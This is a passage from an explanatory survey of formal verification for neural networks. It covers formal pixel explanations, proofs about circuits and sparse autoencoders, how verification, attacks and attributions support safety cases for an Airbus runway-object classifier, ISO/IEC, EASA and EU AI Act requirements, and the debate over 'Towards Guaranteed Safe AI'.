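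This comparison relied on looking at the maps for selected images and did not measure how much of the object each map covered. The networks came from different projects and had different designs, so training may not be the only cause of the differences. The choice of verifier seems to matter less. For the robustly trained networks, IBP and DeepZ, a tighter method, ranked the same unit as most important in at least 97.8% of the CIFAR-10 proofs that both could complete.

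All four networks had proofs at the same tiny radius and would get the same "verified" label, but the proofs relied on visibly different parts of the image. TriGuard's general point holds in this respect, although its own metrics do not establish it.

### Explanations that come with a proof

A formal explanation is a set of pixels, chosen using a verifier, whose values guarantee that the network's answer stays the same even if every other pixel changes by up to ε. The explanation is minimal if letting any one of its pixels change too would allow the answer to change.

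In an example with three pixels and a margin of 1, the margin can fall by 7, 5 and 4 times the change in the first, second and third pixels, respectively. If every pixel can change by up to ε = 0.1, the margin can fall by 1.6, so the network is not robust. Holding the first pixel fixed limits the fall to 0.9, which keeps the margin positive, so that pixel alone is a minimal explanation.

This minimal set of fixed pixels is not the only one. The usual algorithm releases the pixels one at a time and fixes each pixel whose release could change the answer. If it starts with the most influential pixel, it releases the 7 but must then fix the 5 and the 4. If it starts with the least influential, it releases the 4 and the 5 and fixes only the 7. Both sets are minimal, but their sizes differ because the algorithm released the pixels in a different order.

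Now reduce ε to 0.06. Releasing all three pixels lowers the margin by at most 0.96, so the image is verified and no pixel needs to stay fixed. The same happens for every verified image at the radius of its proof:

1. The proof establishes that the answer is constant when every pixel varies by up to ε.
2. The empty set therefore meets the definition of a formal explanation, because it holds no pixel fixed.
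3. It is minimal, since it has no pixel to release.
4. No other set is minimal, because releasing a pixel from it could never change the answer.

A non-empty minimal explanation therefore exists only if the ball contains an image that the network classifies differently. At a given radius, no image can have both a robustness proof and a non-empty explanation. If a network has a certified accuracy of 64% at 2/255, at least 64% of the test images have an empty explanation at that radius. An auditor who wants both a proof and a useful explanation for the same image has to use a larger radius for the explanation.

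*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) explains the answers of a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, trained for robustness at 2/255, using a radius of 16/255. Its program, FaVeX, first releases every pixel at once, which is an ordinary verification query. If that query succeeds, the explanation is empty and the program stops. The query usually fails, and FaVeX then halves the set of pixels until it finds groups that it can safely release together. Once the verifier fails on a single pixel, FaVeX tests the remaining pixels one by one, starting with those that lower the margin least.

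Timeouts make the results harder to interpret because a standard formal explanation keeps a pixel fixed whether the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Some of the fixed pixels may therefore be irrelevant. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban separate the two cases and let the pixels that timed out vary during later queries. This enlarges the set of images each query covers and makes counterexamples easier to find. The table gives their CIFAR-10 averages, with a limit of 60 seconds per query.

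| Network and radius | Method | Pixels in the explanation | Of these, with a counterexample | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, 8/255 | standard | 461 | 0 | 2.5 hours |
| Three layers, 8/255 | undecided pixels released | 462 | 210 | 19 minutes |
| Seven layers, 16/255 | standard | 731 | 0 | 7.1 hours |
| Seven layers, 16/255 | undecided pixels released | 733 | 467 | 1.8 hours |

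The averages cover ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. The standard method included every pixel in these explanations because of a timeout. The newer method shows that hundreds of pixels can change the network's answer when they change together with the released ones. An explanation of several hundred pixels is still too large to help a person much. On very small networks, with 100 ReLUs, FaVeX takes about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 468 seconds when it tests the pixels one at a time.

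A formal explanation does not distinguish between wrong answers, though some are much worse than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign, which a classifier might confuse with a "no passing" sign or, far more dangerously, with a 60 km/h limit. The paper's method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by their influence on one chosen confusion. It then searches for the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all change by up to ε while the correct class provably still scores higher than the chosen wrong class.

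ViTaX guarantees that the answer stays the same when the pixels it returns vary and the others stay fixed, which is the reverse of a formal explanation. In the three-pixel example at ε = 0.1, with a single rival class, it would also return the pixel with weight 7, but its guarantee would cover changes to that pixel, the most sensitive of the three, instead of changes to the other two. For a verified image, ViTaX would return the whole picture if its bounds were tight enough. Wang and colleagues tested it on digits, letters, traffic signs and an aircraft-taxiing task, but not on CIFAR-10.

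### Proofs about the inside of a network

Explanations can also identify parts of the network instead of pixels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its answers, often by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour. They test a candidate circuit by replacing everything outside it with fixed values and checking, usually on a sample of inputs, whether the output stays nearly the same.

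Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, check circuits by proof instead of by sampling. They join the full network and the circuit into one network that receives a single image, then use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs throughout a perturbation ball. A related check proves that the circuit still works when the values outside it vary over a continuous range. In their experiments on image classifiers, circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching the network after even infinitesimal changes to the input.

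The paper also examines what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. In one example, a three-component circuit stops matching the full network if any one component is removed, but still matches it if two particular components are removed together. A search that tests one removal at a time would stop at three components, although one is enough.

These proofs concern the explanation rather than the label. A circuit can provably match a network across a ball even when the network assigns different labels within it. A network can also be robust on an image for which nobody has found a small circuit.

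Language models are harder, because researchers often explain them using a second network trained to imitate part of the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), these networks are sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which represent the model's internal values with a small number of active features that people can label. Small paraphrases of a sentence often changed which features were most active. For one autoencoder attached to GPT-2, a small early language model, replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the original and new sets of 20 strongest features to 0.27 in the worst layer, on a scale where 1 means the sets are identical.

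Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound how far the autoencoder could depart from the model over a continuous set of altered inputs. Training with these bounds cut the proven maximum error by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain. The autoencoder may not be the main cause, since GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

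## How much can each kind of evidence support in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It starts from a broad claim, such as "this camera system will not make taxiing an aircraft more dangerous", and breaks it into narrower claims until each one can be backed by a test result, a proof or an analysis. Every step from evidence to claim depends on an assumption, and reviewers look for findings that would defeat the claim.

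Clean accuracy, attacks, verification and attributions can all appear in the same safety case, but they support different claims.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Assumption behind the claim | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | The classifier will be right on about this share of images in use | The test images are a random sample of the images it will meet | Much lower accuracy with a new camera, place or season |
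| Failed attacks | An attacker with similar methods and computing time will rarely find a counterexample | The attack was strong enough for this network | A better attack that succeeds |
| Verification | No image in the stated set gets a wrong label | The verifier is sound, and the program in use computes the function it analysed | One counterexample inside the set |
| Attributions | The classifier relies on these parts of the image | The scores reflect what the network computes | The answer stays the same when those parts change |

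A failed attack supports a safety claim only if stronger attacks would also fail, and that assumption has often been wrong. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) notes that many models looked robust against weak attacks and then scored essentially 0% against stronger ones. A successful attack refutes a safety claim with almost no assumptions, so attacks are much better at refuting such claims than at supporting them.

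Verification supports its claim more strongly than the other kinds of evidence do, but the claim is only that no image in a given set gets a wrong label. To show that the system is safe, an engineer also has to show that the set includes the changes that will occur in use, and that wrong labels are what would cause the harm.

### The Airbus taxiing classifier

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, verified a network that Airbus was developing to help pilots notice objects on the ground while taxiing. The images come from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights over two years. The researchers cropped a grey-scale image centred on each object and reduced it to 32×32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and four classes, for aircraft, vehicles, people and "negative" (no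 object). It labels 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%).

For those 1,145 images, the team checked three kinds of change:

- Noise lets every pixel value change independently by up to ε, which is the usual perturbation ball.
- Brightness adds the same amount to every pixel value, up to β in either direction.
- Contrast stretches or shrinks each value's distance from a fixed mean, x′ᵢ = μ + c(xᵢ − μ), with μ = 0.2585 and c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

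Like the haze formula, brightness and contrast each become an extra first layer with a single varying input. Brightness and noise can vary together because the network adds them. Contrast multiplies the pixel values, so combining it with noise would mean multiplying two varying quantities. Verifiers typically support only linear operations, so the team checked contrast alone.

Five noise levels and six brightness levels give 30 combinations per image, and contrast adds nine levels. The verifier, Marabou, had to run on only some of these because, as in the search for an image's critical ε, each proof also settles the lower levels and each counterexample the higher ones. On a grid of noise against brightness, a staircase-shaped border therefore separates proofs from counterexamples, and the program only has to follow it. This took 13,231 verifier calls for 1,097 images, about 12 per image,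 and the program deduced the other 59% of the results. For contrast, a binary search needed 3,915 calls, about 3.4 per image instead of nine. Even with time limits of 6¼ hours per query and 80 hours per image, the noise and brightness analysis timed out on the other 48 images, which the published counts leave out.

| Change | Level | Verified | Falsified | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (β) | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
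| Brightness (β) | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast (γ) | 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast (γ) | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast (γ) | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise (ε) | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise (ε) | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise (ε) | 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, which they find somewhat reassuring because lighting conditions are so hard to predict. This ranking follows partly from the definitions. A noise ball of radius 0.1 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.1 and every contrast change of up to about 0.13, so the network could not have been more robust to noise at that level than to those changes. The size of the gap is more informative. At 0.1, the verifier proved 98% of the images robust to brightness shifts, whereas at most 24% can be robust to noise.

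The poor noise results are also weak evidence about ordinary camera noise, because a proof has to hold for the worst pattern of changes and random noise rarely comes close to it. Shrinking the picture weakens independent noise too, by a factor of seven if each of the 32×32 pixels is the average of 49 pixels in the original 224×224 crop. The noise results matter mostly if someone might tamper with the image.

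The brightness results have the opposite gap, because the formula doesn't cap pixel values. If two pixels at 0.7 and 0.9 both brighten by 0.3, the formula gives 1.0 and 1.2, but an overexposed camera would record 1.0 for both. The proof doesn't cover the overexposed image, where the two pixels no longer differ.

### What an engineer could conclude

An engineer could defend this statement: "On 1,044 of 1,342 test images (78%), the classifier gives the right label at every uniform brightness shift of up to 0.2, ignoring overexposure." The 1,342 images include those that the network misclassified and those for which verification timed out. This kind of figure helps engineers compare candidate networks and find their weak points. Airbus seems to use the analysis that way, since Elboher and colleagues note that these networks will not go into products and that such analyses support work on more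 robust ones.

The statement does not establish that the taxiing aid is safe. The network mislabels 197 test images before any change, and the harm depends on which mistakes it makes. Labelling a person as "negative" could hide a hazard, while labelling a vehicle as an aircraft would probably still make the pilot look. The published totals do not separate these errors. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe a check called targeted robustness that would separate them, because it proves only that one particular wrong label cannot occur. For the taxiing aid, the check would be that a picture of a person cannot be labelled "negative".

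Grese and Pasareanu also suggest using verified regions as run-time guards, so that a system can check whether a proof covers a given input. To enlarge the regions, they group similar inputs that share a label and verify a ball around the centre of each group. A new image with 1,024 pixels will seldom fall inside any verified region, so this approach is more promising for networks with only a handful of inputs.

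The rest of the safety case would have to cover the parts of the system that the verifier did not check. The system has to find the object before the program can crop an image centred on it, and the pilot has to notice the alert in time to brake.

### What CIFAR-10 cannot supply

Airbus could measure how much the brightness of its pictures varies between dawn and noon and compare the result with β. Nobody can do the same for CIFAR-10, because the dataset isn't tied to a particular camera, location or user. The radius of 8/255 is a research convention, not a measurement of how photographs vary in use.

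The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that regulators ask what a system is for, where its operating domain ends and what it should not be used for. These questions have no answers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. EASA's framework also requires developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the machine-learning component must work as expected. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this definition then guides how data are selected and collected. CIFAR-10 has no such definition, so its images were not chosen to represent one.

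CIFAR-10 also defines no hazards. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts the same as mistaking a truck for an automobile, and neither error is linked to any harm. Each class makes up exactly a tenth of the test set, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often a dangerous situation would arise. Without a hazard, there is also no basis for setting an acceptable error rate.

A larger dataset of the same kind would not be enough for the most critical functions. If a classifier makes no errors on n random test images, its true error rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about e⁻³, or 0.05. A perfect score on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would show only that the error rate is below about 0.03%. Aviation rules usually require the probability of a potentially catastrophic failure to be at most about one in a billion per flight hour. Designers reach such figures with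 backups and independent checks, and the classifier is only one part of the safety argument.

### What interpretability may add

A classifier can be accurate on its test set, withstand every attack and pass verification while relying on the wrong feature. Suppose a program for telling wolves from huskies answers "wolf" whenever the lower half of the photograph has an average brightness above 0.5, so that in effect it detects snow. For a wolf on snow with an average of 0.8, no change of less than 0.3 per pixel value can alter the answer, so the proof at 8/255 succeeds easily. If every wolf in the test set stands on snow and no husky does, clean accuracy is also perfect, but the program will label a husky on snow as a wolf. An attribution map would put all the weight on the ground, and a reviewer might notice that.

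In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, had snow behind them. They showed its answers to 27 students with some training in machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but only three still did after they saw which parts of the pictures it had used. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause of its answers rose from 12 to 25.

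In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted signals and tested whether explanations would reveal these signals to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tried were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a planted signal that the network did not use.

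The nearest evidence on CIFAR-10 itself comes from Banerjee and colleagues, who found that proofs for ordinarily trained networks often depend on background pixels. They did not test whether those networks fail when the background changes.

Attributions are therefore more useful for finding possible problems than for confirming them or ruling them out. If a map highlights snow, an engineer can test the classifier on photographs of wolves on grass and huskies on snow, and the safety case should cite the accuracy on those photographs. A map that highlights the animal gives much weaker support, because attribution methods can miss a spurious feature.

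### Standards and regulation in late 2026

The guidance closest to the methods in this field is Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), which covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods. Users describe the network mathematically, state a requirement and apply a formal method, which yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The ISO/IEC catalogue still listed the first edition in July 2026.

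ISO/IEC requires users who claim stability, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes, to state at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property they expect. Comparing two networks requires the same task, domain and objective. A "verified" tick without a radius, like those in TriGuard, does not meet these conditions. A certified accuracy with a stated radius is better, but it is still a collection of local results. ISO/IEC warns that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples, and says a stability criterion should hold throughout a domain, not only on examples such as validation data. The standard also includes "relevance", a ranking of inputs by their effect on the output, so it treats something like attribution as a property to assess.

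EASA is still developing its detailed guidance on AI. It published the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, and opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. The evidence it wants covers requirements, data quality, verification, robustness testing and monitoring in use, along with "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment". Applicants should expect questions about normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

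Formal methods can contribute to a safety case, but their role is limited so far. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, reports a study by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. They applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. They concluded that the methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of EASA's certification objectives, but that the tools need further development to handle larger models.

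Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more general. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. Backup systems are one way to achieve robustness. The article sets no perturbation radius or minimum score and does not mention formal proof.

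These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. A system that meets a harmonised standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. By October 2026 the only such standard covered quality management, so no robustness test or proof yet gives a system that presumption. In aviation, the Act takes effect through aviation law, and EASA's proposed specifications are meant to adapt its high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to aviation.

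### Can proofs guarantee that AI is safe?

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend formal verification far beyond perturbation balls. Their paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes quantitative safety guarantees built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. Robustness verification is a very small case of this scheme, in which the perturbation ball serves as the world model and the specification is that the label stays correct.

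A guarantee of this kind might put the probability of harm below some small number δ, but only if the world model and the specification are right. Allowing for the possibility that they are not gives

P(harm) ≤ δ + P(the world model or the specification is wrong).

If δ is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the total bound is about 1%. A better verifier can reduce δ but not the chance of an important omission, and the disagreement is mainly about how small that chance can get.

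The critic Andrew Dickson thinks the gap between what can be proved and what a safety case must show will stay large for the harms that matter most. In Dickson's view, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Harm from misinformation is even harder to rule out, because it depends on who reads a text and what they do with it. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions and check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

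Dickson cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as an example of what formal methods achieve. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Eliminating every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

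Defenders reply that this objection applies to a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a set area or after a set time. None of these requires simulating a human body. To address the worry about mismatched machines, they propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own keys.

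A world model also does not have to be exact. IBP's proofs are valid even though it allows for combinations of values that no image can produce. A cautious world model could likewise cover everything that might happen and some things that cannot. As on CIFAR-10, a looser model would make the verifier return "unknown" more often, and a system that acts only with a proof would then do very little.

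Dickson also argued that AI would help mainly with proofs and much less with models and specifications. Help with proofs would make the verifier less of an obstacle, but people would still have to specify what to prove. Kohli and colleagues, who work on verification, had acknowledged in 2019 that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely.

The two sides are closer on narrow guarantees than on broad ones. Dickson expects formal methods to keep improving the software in drones, cars and power plants, and doubts only that they will give strong guarantees about the physical world. It is harder to say how much harm the narrow guarantees would prevent. An engineer could today specify a synthesiser that provably rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but it would not stop someone who had designed a new pathogen.
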